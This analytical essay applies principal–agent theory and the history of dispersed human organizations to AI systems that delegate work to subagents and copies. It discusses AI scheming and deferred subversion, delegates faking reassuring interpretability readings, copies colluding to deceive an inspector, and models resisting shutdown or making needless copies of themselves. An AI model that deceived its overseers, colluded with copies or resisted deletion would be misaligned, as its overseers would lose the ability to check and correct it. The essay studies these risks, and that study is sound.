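The merged system can also test a delegate before relying on it, by giving it the same job twenty times from the same starting point, which no employer can do with a person. A delegate that works thoroughly succeeds at least 16 times with probability 0.96, and one that skimps does so with probability 0.05. However, the trials are informative only if the delegate works the same way when it knows the result will count.

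In the example, even a large supply of identical copies could not drive down the 24 that each delegate keeps by offering to work for less. A delegate that accepted a bonus of 30 would expect 15 from thorough work and 18 from skimping, so it would skimp, and the principal would be worse off than with the bonus of 40.

### Whether agency theory fits AI

Rauba and colleagues argue that economists' remedies for hidden action and hidden information also suit systems of language models. They first claim that the supervisor cannot see everything. Each agent has seen material that the supervisor has not, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Nobody can read an agent's intentions from its numerical parameters. The agent's written reasoning may be hidden, or may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. A supervisor that reviewed all of an agent's work would lose much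 of the benefit of delegating.

The paper illustrates the remedy with a gold mine. The owner makes $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 otherwise. Hard work costs the miner $10 and raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. The paper puts the smallest effective bonus at $100 and the owner's resulting profit at about $1,433, but its figures imply a bonus of 10 ÷ (2/3 − 1/3) = $30 and a profit of $1,480. The paper's conclusion still holds, since the owner makes only $1,000 without a bonus. But the gold mine is an easy case, because $10 of effort adds $500 of expected output. In the worked example above, 12 of effort adds only 30, and the principal does better without a bonus.

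The paper then applies the theory to scheming, which it defines as an agent deliberately withholding or distorting information to advance an aim its principal does not share. Researchers on AI deception distinguish covert subversion, in which an agent secretly works against its principal now, from deferred subversion, in which it behaves well until it has gained trust and power. Rauba and colleagues see the first as moral hazard and the second as adverse selection, and think the new terms are unnecessary. They admit that the line between the two is less clear for AI, because it depends on when a contract begins, and nobody has settled what it means to enter a contract with a language model.

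They also reply to the objection that real agents are not rational maximizers. They say the assumption suits language models better than it suits people, because designers train the models to optimize an objective. This fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which relies on agents acquiring goals that nobody trained into them. If that happens, the principal may not know what the agent is maximizing, and then cannot design a reward for it. Another objection is that better technology will let a supervisor see everything. They answer that there would be little reason to delegate without monitoring costs, but signal delay is a reason to delegate even without those costs.

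The paper's proposed research includes audits triggered by an agent's odd behavior, reputation systems, and tournaments between agents. Reputation systems and tournaments need a prize that the agent wants, and the paper leaves open what that would be for a language model. Experiments are needed to determine whether language-model agents respond to incentives as the theory predicts.

Carlier and Tom Davidson are more doubtful in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), which responds to a dispute between Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence by pursuing aims slightly different from ours. Hanson thought this would require enormous agency rents, meaning what an agent gains from a job beyond the minimum it would accept (24 in the worked example). He argued that nothing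 in the large economic literature on agency suggested rents that large. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that ordinary rents would be enough, because the harm comes later, when AIs use the wealth they have collected. Agency models do not cover what agents do with their rents.

They list several reasons why existing results may not carry over:

- Economists usually assume that the principal is at least as capable as the agent. After a long search that included asking contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party.
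- Almost all models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Many accidents that people fear from AI would come from an action nobody had thought of, like the cover-up in the example.
- Results change a great deal with small changes in the assumptions. In the example, a rise in the value of success from 100 to 121 is enough to change the principal's best policy.
- Most models assume that somebody can enforce the contract, which may not be true if the agent is very powerful.

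They are less worried about the missing wage, since an economic model could replace it with computing time or anything else the AI values. They conclude that we can learn little about AI from existing models, but that new ones might help estimate the rents that AI agents could extract.

Wei Dai asked why imperfect monitoring should give the agent any rent, since a principal who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer could push the agent down to the minimum it would accept. One answer, shown in the worked example, is that the agent may have nothing to lose, in which case it keeps a rent of 24 even though the principal sets the terms. If the agent can pay a deposit, Dai is right and its rent is zero.

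Hanson objected that critics can say of any economic theory that its results depend on unproven assumptions. He also thought that real employers are often unaware of what their staff might do, so if this mattered much, models that leave it out should already be failing to explain ordinary agency problems. Economists had told Carlier and Davidson that people learn little from models with an unaware principal, because the conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson replied that supply and demand is just as simple and still useful. He is right that a simple model can be useful, but one that starts with a list of the agent's actions can't show whether that list is complete, and that is the main uncertainty about a capable AI. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) starts from the same difficulty. Contracts between people usually leave out some contingencies, such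 as what a buyer owes for peas that turn out rotten, and the paper proposes applying economists' research on such contracts to AI.

One reader of Carlier and Davidson's post thought that the problem of enforcement rests on a misunderstanding, because people will not sign legal contracts with AIs. Instead, they will decide what the AI is motivated to do, and the AI will have its own reasons to keep that motivation. Carlier and Davidson agreed that enforcement would not usually be a problem, but preferred to keep a legal contract separate from an agent's motives, which economists represent by its utility function. This difference matters a great deal for a merged system because it makes its own delegates. It could try to build one that puts a weight of at least 0.4 on the result, and if it succeeded, it would not need a bonus or a monitor. Agency theory shows how much concern for the result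 is enough, but takes the agent's preferences as given, so it offers no method for producing that concern or checking that it is there.

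## Monitoring and shared doctrine in dispersed human organizations

An organization whose staff work out of sight can monitor them and reward the behaviour it observes. It can also hire people who already share its goals and train them until they pursue those goals unsupervised. Doctrine means the goals and habits of judgment that this training instils. Organizations spread over forests, oceans and battlefields have tried both methods, usually together. Their records are the closest human evidence on subagents that have to act before the centre can answer.

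### The forest rangers

In the 1950s the US Forest Service depended on district rangers, who each ran a stretch of national forest, selling timber, issuing grazing permits and fighting fires. The loggers and ranchers they regulated were also their neighbours. Rangers worked far from colleagues and superiors, and according to Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, the Service could easily have lost control of them but stayed strongly unified. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied five rangers in different parts of the country to find out why.

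*The Forest Ranger* (Kaufman, 1960) found that the US Forest Service used both monitoring and shared doctrine. It monitored rangers closely, although it rarely saw them. A manual settled many decisions in advance, and rangers kept official diaries of their working days, filed reports and received inspectors. Members of the public could appeal against a ranger's decisions, so they also acted as unpaid monitors. The Service moved rangers between districts, and each newcomer could see what his predecessor had neglected. A ranger who neglected his work would have had to make his diary and reports agree, and an inspector or the next ranger could still have discovered the neglect by looking at the forest.

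The Service also worked to shape what rangers wanted. It recruited foresters who liked the life, trained them after they joined, and encouraged them to identify with the Service. Frequent transfers helped here too, because a ranger who expected to leave in a few years had less reason to side with the local ranchers. Kaufman called the result voluntary conformity. Rangers mostly did what headquarters would have chosen because they had come to see the job the same way.

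The study covered only five rangers, all under both kinds of control, so it cannot show how much each kind contributed. In a later commentary, *Let's Look Again*, Kaufman added that he had looked only at the management of the national forests. He had aimed to describe how policy became action in the field, not to judge the policy. The book is therefore evidence about slack, but not about whether the Service was pursuing the right goal.

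### Private trade overseas

The Hudson's Bay Company received a royal monopoly on trade around Hudson Bay in 1670. Its posts bought furs from Indigenous trappers. Ships from London normally came once a year, so a post manager who sent a question to head office waited about a year for an answer. In the meantime he could use the company's goods to buy furs for himself.

Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, dispute historians' claim that such delays made managers uncontrollable. They argue that the company understood the problem and took steps to reduce it through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims. In *Managing the Manager*, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) built a principal–agent model of the company and calibrated it with the company's own records. They estimated that agency was a potential problem for chartered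 companies but that this one had its managers under control. Their estimate depends on the model's assumptions about what the managers could do and what they wanted.

The English East India Company gave its staff much more freedom to pursue their own interests. Its employees, called servants, traded for the company and, on the side, for themselves. Junior clerks earned as little as £5 a year in the eighteenth century, so private trade was the main reason to take the job. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concludes that private trade and dismissal together made the contracts work, even though servants used company resources for their own business. Salaries and the bonds servants posted before going abroad did little to enforce the contracts.

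This fits the worked example, in which a delegate works thoroughly without a bonus if failing means losing something it values at 40. A dismissed servant lost his private trade, so the more he earned from it, the more he feared dismissal. The company could therefore motivate servants by letting them trade for themselves, which cost it little as long as they kept to goods and routes it did not want.

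The East India Company's tolerance of its employees' private trade was harmless only while they had little power. After the company's military victory at Plassey in 1757, its employees in Bengal used passes meant for company goods to avoid the local ruler's taxes on their own trade. The dispute helped start a war in 1763, which the company won. In the 1780s and 1790s the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, forbade tax officials to trade and paid them far higher salaries.

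*Employee Opportunism in Two Early Modern British Trading Companies* argues that neither company had found a solution, since overseas agents largely acted in their own interest and the companies could only sometimes persuade them to do otherwise. Both companies nevertheless lasted for more than 250 years, while most of the overseas trading companies failed. Their longevity is weak evidence of control, because a company with a profitable monopoly can survive a lot of slack. Understanding the problem is not enough either. The Royal African Company, which had a royal patent for trade with West Africa, collapsed although its managers and stockholders knew well what was going wrong.

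### Mission command

Armies have shorter delays than trading companies, but a delay of a few minutes can decide a battle. In the nineteenth century the Prussian army developed a practice that the American and British armies now call mission command. The commander tells a subordinate what to achieve and why, and the subordinate decides how.

Suppose an officer is ordered to hold a bridge, and the purpose is to keep the enemy from crossing the river. If the enemy starts to cross at a ford two miles upstream, an officer who knows only the order will stay at the bridge, while one who knows its purpose will move to the ford. Knowing the purpose lets him handle cases that no list of conditional orders would have included. The Prussians liked to tell of a major who excused a blunder by saying that he had followed orders. A prince answered that the king had made him a major so that he would know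 when not to follow them.

Giving a subordinate freedom works only if the commander can predict roughly what the subordinate will do with it. Armies therefore put officers through the same schools and exercises for years, and teach them a common way of reading a situation. They still use reports, inspections and courts-martial. An officer may choose how to stop the enemy but not whether to stop them, and he has to report his move so that the neighbouring units can adjust.

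With better communication, commanders are tempted to take back the discretion they gave subordinates. In Vietnam, American commanders circled over the fighting in helicopters and directed small units by radio. They could reach a unit immediately but could not see what the soldiers saw under the trees. Armies often credit their victories to mission command, but better equipment, larger numbers and weaker opponents could also explain many of them, so the military record is weaker evidence for mission command than those armies suggest.

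### When shared values replace measurement

*Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) gives the standard account of when an organization should rely on shared values. It starts from the cost of satisfying both sides of an exchange that they are getting what they expected. This cost rises when their goals differ and when each person's contribution is hard to measure. An organization has to reduce at least one of these problems.

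| Form of control | Difference in goals | Difficulty of measuring work | What members need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | High | Low | Prices |
| Bureaucracy | Moderately high | Moderately high | Rules |
| Clan | Low | High | Traditions |

In a market, goals can differ widely because each side can see what it gets. In a bureaucracy, superiors compare people's work with set standards. Ouchi's example is a steel mill whose 10,000 workers could in theory all be independent traders. The mill employs them instead because nobody can tell how much value each one adds to the steel. If tasks become so interdependent or unusual that any standard would be arbitrary, bureaucracy fails too, and a clan is the only option left. Ouchi took the word from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who used it for a group that resembles a network of kin but need not share blood.

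A clan socializes its members until they want to do what is best for the group. Ouchi describes Japanese firms that hired inexperienced workers, taught them to accept the company's goals, and paid them by length of service and number of dependents, which are easy to verify but don't measure performance. Such a firm can control work without measuring it. An employee who agreed with all the employer's aims would also demand no extra pay for the risk of receiving distasteful orders.

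Ouchi points out that clans can direct people more tightly than contracts or rules do. He cites a study of utopian communities, such as Oneida and Amana, whose strict discipline came from neither contracts nor surveillance. Rules cover only the cases that somebody foresaw, and exceptions go up the hierarchy until they overload it. Traditions can amount to an unwritten theory of how the organization should work, and a member who grasps that theory can deduce the right rule for any decision. A subagent on Mars would need a similar theory to handle cases that its rules don't cover.

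Close colleagues in a clan judge each other's work by subtle signs, which are good enough for learning but would not stand up in a contract dispute. Ouchi concludes that any tendency toward self-serving behaviour will be destructive in a clan, because the clan cannot audit closely enough to stop it. If work is very hard to measure and goals also differ a lot, none of the three forms works. Ouchi suggests that control then becomes a ceremony, and gives school systems as an example.

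His framework explains why the forest rangers needed more than inspection. An inspector could count trees, but would find it hard to judge how well a ranger had balanced timber against recreation. The framework also suggests that a merged system should use doctrine where it cannot tell good work from bad, not just because the work is far away. For example, a principal on Earth can measure how much water a distant drilling subagent produces.

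### Experiments on watching people

Experiments can vary one method while holding the other fixed, which is not possible with historical cases. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment at a company that raised money by telephone from sixteen call centres. Callers earned more if they reported more pledges, so they could gain by reporting false ones. The company phoned some of the supposed donors to check. For the experiment, it varied how many false claims it appeared to detect but privately kept a fuller count, so the researchers could see how much callers cheated when they thought checks were rare.

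The economists were testing what they call the rational cheater model, which predicts that employees shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. A significant fraction of callers made more false claims when detection became less likely, as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not change their behavior. How callers responded was related to how they thought the company treated them in general. A single audit rate will therefore be too low for some staff and unnecessary for others, and the company may be unable to tell which is which.

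Monitoring one part of a job can also harm another. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, students were paid to identify euro coins. The researchers monitored the quality of the work and penalized mistakes, but did not monitor punctuality or theft. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties were harsh. It substantially reduced punctuality under both harsh and mild penalties, and had no effect on theft, which 10% of participants committed. Holmström and Milgrom's model explains why a reward might pull effort from one task to another, but it does not obviously explain why mild monitoring made people less punctual without improving their coin work.

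One possible explanation is that people resent distrust. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in a laboratory in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. An agent received 120 points and chose how many to give the principal, who received double that amount. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum if not, so a selfish principal who expects such an agent should always set a minimum.

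| Minimum available | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 48% |

A minimum of 5 halved what the average agent gave. It forced the selfish agents to give a little, but the others gave much less than they would have freely. A minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for this. Agents did not hold back in the same way when the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the minimum, which suggests that they objected to the principal's distrust, not the limit itself. The game lasted minutes and the players were strangers, so the effect sizes probably do not carry over to a career in the Forest Service. But weak control did worse than either trust or strong control, which agrees with the coin experiment.

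### A trial of mission training

Far fewer experiments test doctrine, because instilling it takes time. In *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (2023), Muhammad Yasir Khan worked with the government of Pakistan to study community health workers, whose main duty is to visit households every month. Khan randomly assigned workers in 710 communities to receive training meant to strengthen their commitment to the organization's mission, pay linked to performance, or both.

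Performance pay increased only home visits, the task it rewarded. Mission training increased home visits and also improved tasks that earned no reward. An early draft, Khan's *Organizational Mission, Financial Rewards and Performance of Bureaucrats*, estimated that mission training made workers five percentage points more likely to perform their duties. The published version, Khan (2025), *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, also reports better health among children in the communities these workers served.

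The group that received both treatments made fewer extra visits than the group that received only pay, because its workers also put more effort into other duties. The trained workers may have been dividing their time more sensibly, but if the government had counted only visits, it would have concluded that mission training weakened the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict this shift in effort if training made workers care about the whole job.

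The trial is the best evidence here that an organization can change what distant staff do without measuring it, but it does not show that training gave anyone a new goal. People who become health workers probably care about children's health already, and the training may have reminded them why the job matters. An effect of five percentage points is also far from the complete socialization that Ouchi's clan requires.

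### How doctrine fails

Drift is a slow change in doctrine that nobody decided to make. Ouchi argues that traditions are hard to learn because nobody writes them down, so newcomers may need years to pick them up, and high staff turnover interrupts the process. About 90% of the Forest Service rangers Kaufman described were white men trained as foresters, whereas a later study found that only 40% had trained as foresters and more than 30% were women. *Kaufman, Herbert Forest Ranger 30 Years Later* (Tipple and Wellman, 1991) describes how environmental laws and public involvement opened up a relatively closed system. Much of this change was not drift, because Congress, the Service's own principal, had passed the laws. An outside observer who saw only that the rangers' values had changed could not tell whether they had drifted or had followed Congress.

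Capture happens when members adopt the aims of the people around them. A ranger who spends twenty years in one valley will know which slopes flood, but will also have friends whose cattle graze there. Transferring him weakens these ties but wastes some of his local knowledge, which was the reason for giving him discretion.

Unity also makes an organization rigid. Kaufman warned that a service so unified and so well adapted to its surroundings would find social change difficult, and it later struggled with the environmental, civil rights and women's movements. An organization that selects people who fit will have few members who notice that its aim needs to change. This would matter for a merged system whose founders disagreed about the facts, because the weights on their goals should then shift as evidence comes in, and delegates unshakeably loyal to the original weights would resist.

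Doctrine can also split an organization. The Franciscan rule forbade friars to own property. As the order grew, it needed buildings and books, and one party accepted arrangements under which the friars used goods that formally belonged to the pope. Another party, the Spirituals, thought this betrayed the founder, and both appealed to the same rule. In 1318 the Inquisition had four Spirituals burned at Marseille, and in 1517, after further disputes, Pope Leo X divided the order in two. Neither side needed a selfish motive, because the rule did not cover a situation its author had not imagined. A stronger commitment to the rule would have made the quarrel worse.

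Finally, recruits can fake belief. Kim Philby had been working for the Soviet Union since 1934, but he had the education and manners that British intelligence looked for in the 1940s, and his colleagues trusted him as one of their own. In 1944 the service put him in charge of its operations against Soviet espionage. Because the service selected people by signs of shared values, he could tell which signs to display, and once he was inside, the trust that made the service efficient protected him.

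### Substitutes and complements

The two methods are substitutes for motivating one known delegate. In the worked example, a delegate works thoroughly if its bonus plus 100 times the weight it gives the result is at least 40. Training that raises the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the necessary bonus from 30 to 20. An organization should use whichever method is cheaper. Training costs a lot at the start and little afterwards, so it suits long careers. Ouchi cites the view that unstable employment is the main threat to this kind of control. Inspection costs the same every time, so it suits short jobs with results that are easy to check.

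A principal needs both monitoring and shared doctrine when it does not know which delegates share its goal. Suppose 100 delegates each do the job in the example. If the principal inspects them all at 10 each and pays them 12 each, it keeps 6,800. If they all care enough to work thoroughly unpaid, it can skip both costs and keep 9,000. Suppose instead that one of them is a faker who produces nothing and does some damage. Trusting them all then leaves the principal with 8,910 minus the damage, which is more than it keeps with inspection unless the damage exceeds 2,110. A health worker who skips visits does far less damage than that, but a spy like Philby can do more. It therefore makes sense to trust people in ordinary posts and inspect the few posts in which one person could do great harm, even if nearly everyone who holds them is loyal.

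Monitoring also depends on doctrine because inspectors are agents themselves. An organization can send a second inspector to check the first, but at some point it has to rely on somebody whom nobody checks. Doctrine depends on monitoring because drift and capture are gradual, and the members affected may not notice them. The executive Chester Barnard, whom Ouchi quotes, held that an organization gets people's efforts "either by the objective inducement it provides or by changing states of mind". He thought it improbable that any organization could exist without using both.

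Combining monitoring with shared doctrine takes some care, because the experiments suggest that light, suspicious supervision can destroy goodwill without deterring cheats. The Forest Service seems to have avoided this, perhaps because every ranger kept a diary and met inspectors, so neither signaled personal distrust. That explanation is consistent with Falk and Kosfeld's finding about minimums that the principal did not choose, but nobody has tested it on rangers.

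### Members that are programs

A merged system could instil doctrine in minutes, where the Forest Service took years, by copying a delegate that already behaves well. But a language model's goals are spread through the same parameters as its knowledge and skills, so the system could not simply move them into another model. If it wanted a small, specialized delegate, it might therefore copy only part of itself and train the rest, without being sure how much of the goal had carried over. Training a model on written principles resembles socializing a recruit, and raises the same doubt about whether the recruit believes the principles or has only learned to recite them.

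A merged system could examine a delegate's parameters and watch its internal computation as it works, whereas no personnel office could read Philby's mind. Researchers can so far interpret only some of a model's parameters and computation, but even a partial reading would help, just as a log with errors in one case out of five was worth nearly as much as perfect monitoring in the worked example. As with the log, the delegate must not be able to produce a reassuring reading while it pursues something else.

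Some of the difficulties of human organizations may not arise in a merged AI system. A subagent that restarts from its original state after each job cannot gradually become attached to the local ranchers, although it also loses local knowledge, such as which slopes flood. A program might not resent inspection, so a merged system might avoid the hidden costs of control. But language models learn from human writing and may have picked up some of the human reaction to being inspected.

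Drift would be easier to detect in a merged system, which could store each delegate's original parameters and compare them with the current ones. An army cannot do this with an officer. The comparison would show exactly which parameters had changed, but a delegate that learns on the job will always have changed. The merged system would still have to work out whether the changes reflected new knowledge about Mars or different goals.

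## Copies as delegates

The merged system can avoid some of this uncertainty by delegating to copies of itself. At the moment of copying, the parameters match exactly, so the copy has whatever makes the merged system pursue its goal. The merged system has no need to teach, reward or monitor it. In the worked example, the copy, like the merged system, values success at 100 and counts the 12 that thorough work uses up. It therefore works thoroughly, and the agency cost is zero.

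As Dai pointed out, copies also lack the usual reason to keep secrets from each other. Suppose a factory can make a pump for 5 and the pump is worth 7 to a mine. If different companies own the two sites, the mine's owner hides the pump's value, the factory's owner guesses and asks for 8, and they miss a trade worth 2. If copies of one AI run both sites, the copy at the mine reports the true value and the copy at the factory builds the pump.

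In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers with copies of itself. The copies review every change to the code and answer every customer. Patel expects no principal–agent problem among them, because every copy works only for the firm's profit and has the judgment to see what matters. In his scenario, a central AI keeps sending out specialized copies and reabsorbing what they learn. He is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how fully automated firms will work.

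The argument holds for a copy that has just started, knows what the original knows, and has a goal that means the same thing wherever it runs. Few useful delegates would meet all of these conditions for long.

### Goals that refer to "me"

Copying a goal exactly does not guarantee that both copies want the same thing. Suppose two copies run two mines, A and B, and the merged system has one spare processor, which would add 6 units of output at mine A or 9 at mine B.

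| Processor goes to | Both copies want "the most output": value to A | Value to B | Each copy wants "the most output from me": value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Mine B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If the copies value total output, both want the processor at mine B. If each values only its own output, each wants the processor for its own mine and stops answering honestly. If copy A claims that its mine would gain 10, the merged system sends the processor there and loses 3. That loss is slack, even though the two programs may be identical. While the original ran only one mine, its behaviour there could not have shown which goal it had, because its own output was the total output.

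Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives even a selfish original a reason to fix this. He was writing about emulations, software models of particular human brains. An original that cares only about its own future selves, and equally about each, will want them to care equally about one another. In the example, it expects to become both copies, so it prefers 9 units at mine B to 6 at mine A. It should rewrite "output from me" as "output from both mines" before it splits, because copy A will no longer have that reason afterward.

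A rewritten goal such as "keep my copies running" still refers to the copies, so a delegate can serve it by making more of them. A goal defined only by the result, such as tonnes of metal delivered, is safer because it doesn't depend on who delivers it. The merged system must then be able to state the result it wants, which brings back the specification gap.

Present-day language models have no settled idea of what "I" refers to. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) further trained five openly available models on five meanings of the word, using 1,200 short dialogues for each meaning. The dialogues stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist, and another model checked that they contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments. Hao and Ho then asked the models to make choices in several situations. In one, a maintainer proposed to shut the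 model down, delete its parameters and replace it with an equally able model. In another, the maintainer proposed to make an extra copy of the model that would not benefit the work. The table gives averages over the five models, in percent.

| What "I" means after training | Judges an identical deployment to be itself | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute | Approves a needless copy of itself |
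|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Its parameters | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Its model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Its goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Its preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| This running process | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

A delegate that identifies with its running process would be awkward for a merged system, because it objects to replacement even by an exact copy of itself. Models with the other four meanings of identity avoid that problem, but they approved the needless copy about three times as often as the untrained models did. In a merged system, such copies would waste computing time.

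Hao and Ho asked hypothetical questions with fixed answers and trained each version only once. No model could copy itself or resist a shutdown. The experiment does show that a small amount of text about identity can change which events a model objects to, so a merged system could not assume that its copies would settle the matter as it would like.

### What the copy does not inherit

Copies can be similar to different degrees, and a reader of AI researcher Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* listed nine. Two AIs may be identical bit for bit, or may share a memory up to some moment and then diverge. They may have the same network but no shared memory, or different networks trained from a common ancestor. The least similar have different architectures.

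Subagents built from language models usually run the same network but have no common memory. According to Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, the company's coding product, Claude Code, increasingly hands parts of a task to subagents, which are other "Claudes" working in parallel. These copies share the dispositions stored in their parameters, but each starts from its own prompt, which supplies much of its goal. If one prompt asks for fast code and another for safe code, the two copies will work toward different goals on the same project.

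Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how a model's prompt interacts with its belief that its partner is a copy. Two models played 20 rounds of a game in which each received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so a point in the pool earned the pair 1.6 points but returned only 0.8 to the player who gave it. The researchers told some models that they were playing another AI agent and others, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

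Models that believed they faced themselves gave 0.4 to 2.8 fewer points per round when both prompts asked for collective welfare, and 2.0 to 3.3 more when both asked for selfish play. The paper's text reports a fall for the selfish pairs too, but its table of averages shows a rise. Most of the differences fell below half a point when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

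Other experiments had models actually play against their copies. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), most of the 16 models that played against both copies and other models cooperated with their copies at least as much as with the others. But in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models always cooperated with both their copies and other large models, so playing a copy made no difference. The same experiments included a game in which two players gain by choosing the same event, but the first prefers opera and the second football. Eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on opera, whichever model was the first player. Opera was also the first option listed, which may explain the result. If it doesn't, the result suggests that an agent's position in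 a system can matter more than which model fills it. In all these games the instructions set the points, so the results show how models play assigned roles but reveal little about goals of their own.

Copies with the same goal and prompt can still disagree about facts. Suppose that drilling under a ridge costs 5 and yields 10 if there is ice. One copy has surveyed the north side and puts the chance of ice at 70%, so it expects to gain 2 and wants to drill. Another has surveyed the south side and puts the chance at 20%, so it expects to lose 3 and refuses. They will agree once they pool their surveys, so any loss before then is a transmission error. Copies that have seen different evidence can also disagree about the founders' weights, if those weights change with the evidence.

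People disagree about how easily copies could pool what they know. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that economics describes people, who cannot share their internal states, and that one powerful AI would not trade with itself, just as the two halves of a brain do not trade with each other. One reader replied that a copy can paste its notes into another's context only until the context is full. The author thought a summary would usually be enough, because people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years, so the knowledge specific to any one job must be small. Another reader objected that a copy also learns from a company's internal documents and its own private reasoning, which other copies never see. The author is probably right about ordinary office jobs, but a merged system delegates most when a decision depends on more facts than the centre can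 process, and a short summary is least adequate in those cases.

### Copies that learn on the job

A copy that updates its own parameters as it works becomes less like the original. Shulman expected emulations to share the loyalties of the saved version they were copied from, and thought their owner could check those loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. He acknowledged that experience might change them, and proposed letting each copy work for a short time, deleting it, and starting a fresh copy from the same saved state. The owner would then have to test only one version thoroughly.

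Resetting a copy erases its local knowledge, which limits how often a reset is worthwhile. Suppose a fresh copy needs two hours to read up on its job, and every hour since its last reset makes its work 1% less valuable to the merged system because its aims have drifted. The best policy is then to reset it about every 20 hours, which still loses a fifth of its output, half to reading and half to drift. Resetting every 5 hours loses 42%, nearly all of it to reading. A real merged system would also have to estimate the rate of drift, which it can do only by testing copies that have been working for a while.

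Shulman proposed avoiding the reading time by saving the copy again once it had learned the job and starting later copies from that version. Each new saved version needs testing, and a long chain of them can drift as a single copy can. Resetting also requires delegates that accept deletion. Shulman thought that emulations concerned for themselves would rather escape than be deleted, and the models that Hao and Ho trained to identify with their running process gave similar answers.

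Hanson's reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, is the source of the remark on value matching and poor coordination that gave Dai pause. Hanson read Shulman as assuming that a mind's values fit into a small file that every part can easily store. He doubted that values can be separated so cleanly from the rest of a large mind. Parts that adapt to different local circumstances may change their values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He also thought that allowing only brief copies of one master version would greatly reduce innovation, because the version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. In his view, property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the same gains with fewer resources. In a merged system, they would bring back the bargaining that the merger removed. But his doubt about values fits language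 models well, since their goals and skills share the same parameters.

Merging is meant to preserve what each copy learns. A copy that masters contract law would send its changed parameters to the others, which would gain the skill without studying. The simplest method is to average the copies. Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0 in two copies, then work on Mars raises it to 2.4 in one and work on the Moon lowers it to 1.6 in the other. The average is 2.0, so the merged parameter keeps neither change. Chips that train one model together avoid this by combining their changes every few steps, before the versions have moved apart. The link to Mars is too slow for a copy there to do this.

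Readers of the essay on left and right brains also objected that copies that learn separately may no longer be compatible, so the only safe way to pass on a skill might be to clone the whole learner. New lessons may also overwrite old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which the essay's author expects researchers to solve. One reader asked how the receiving AI could make sure that the result still served its interests. This question matters most for slack, because a merge that passes on a skill can also pass on a changed aim. Resetting limits drift to one copy for a short time, whereas careless merging would spread it to all of them.

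Training the copies as a group instead has its own problems. Ngo noted that when several agents learn from one shared reward, it is hard to tell which of them earned it. An agent practising a new skill may get in the others' way, which lowers the reward and teaches the agent to stop practising. Ngo also expected members of such a group to be capable of large-scale goals of their own, even if they began as identical copies.

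### Agreeing with each other and with the principal

A copy of the merged system agrees with it only if copying preserves the goal. Suppose the merged system trains one small specialist, and a slight training error leads the specialist to give the first founder's aim a weight of 0.3 where the merged system gives it 0.5. A hundred copies of that specialist, sent to a hundred valleys like the one in the earlier example, will plant a hundred forests, and the merged system will lose 1 in each. The copies will all agree with each other. A hundred separately trained delegates with scattered errors would have built a mixture, and the merged system would have noticed that something was wrong. Comparing copies catches damage to one of them after copying, but not a fault they all started with.

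The same problem weakens review. If a reviewer misses 10% of mistakes, two unrelated reviewers who fail independently will together miss 1%. Two copies may miss the same 10%, so that the second review adds nothing. In Patel's firm, copies of one AI both write and check the code. Giving them different prompts would vary what they notice, so their combined miss rate probably lies between 1% and 10%, but every copy shares the original's misconceptions. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point about power. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, he said, about ten minds will decide almost everything.

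Following the essayist Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that internal planning needs some outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide for a company. A firm of copies that sells to customers can use this measure. A merged system that owned everything would have neither profit and loss nor market prices, so it would need to build in some variety, and with it some of the disagreement that copying was meant to remove.

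Shared aims can also work against the principal. Human employees who want to cheat together have to divide the proceeds and trust each other to keep quiet. Copies of a disloyal delegate have neither problem, because they answer each other truthfully and can predict each other's actions without communicating. Suppose the merged system in the worked example pays 10 for another copy of the delegate to inspect the work, and 12 whenever the inspector reports that the work was thorough. If the delegate skimps and the inspector falsely reports thorough work, the merged system keeps 60 − 22 = 38, compared with 60 if it had done nothing.

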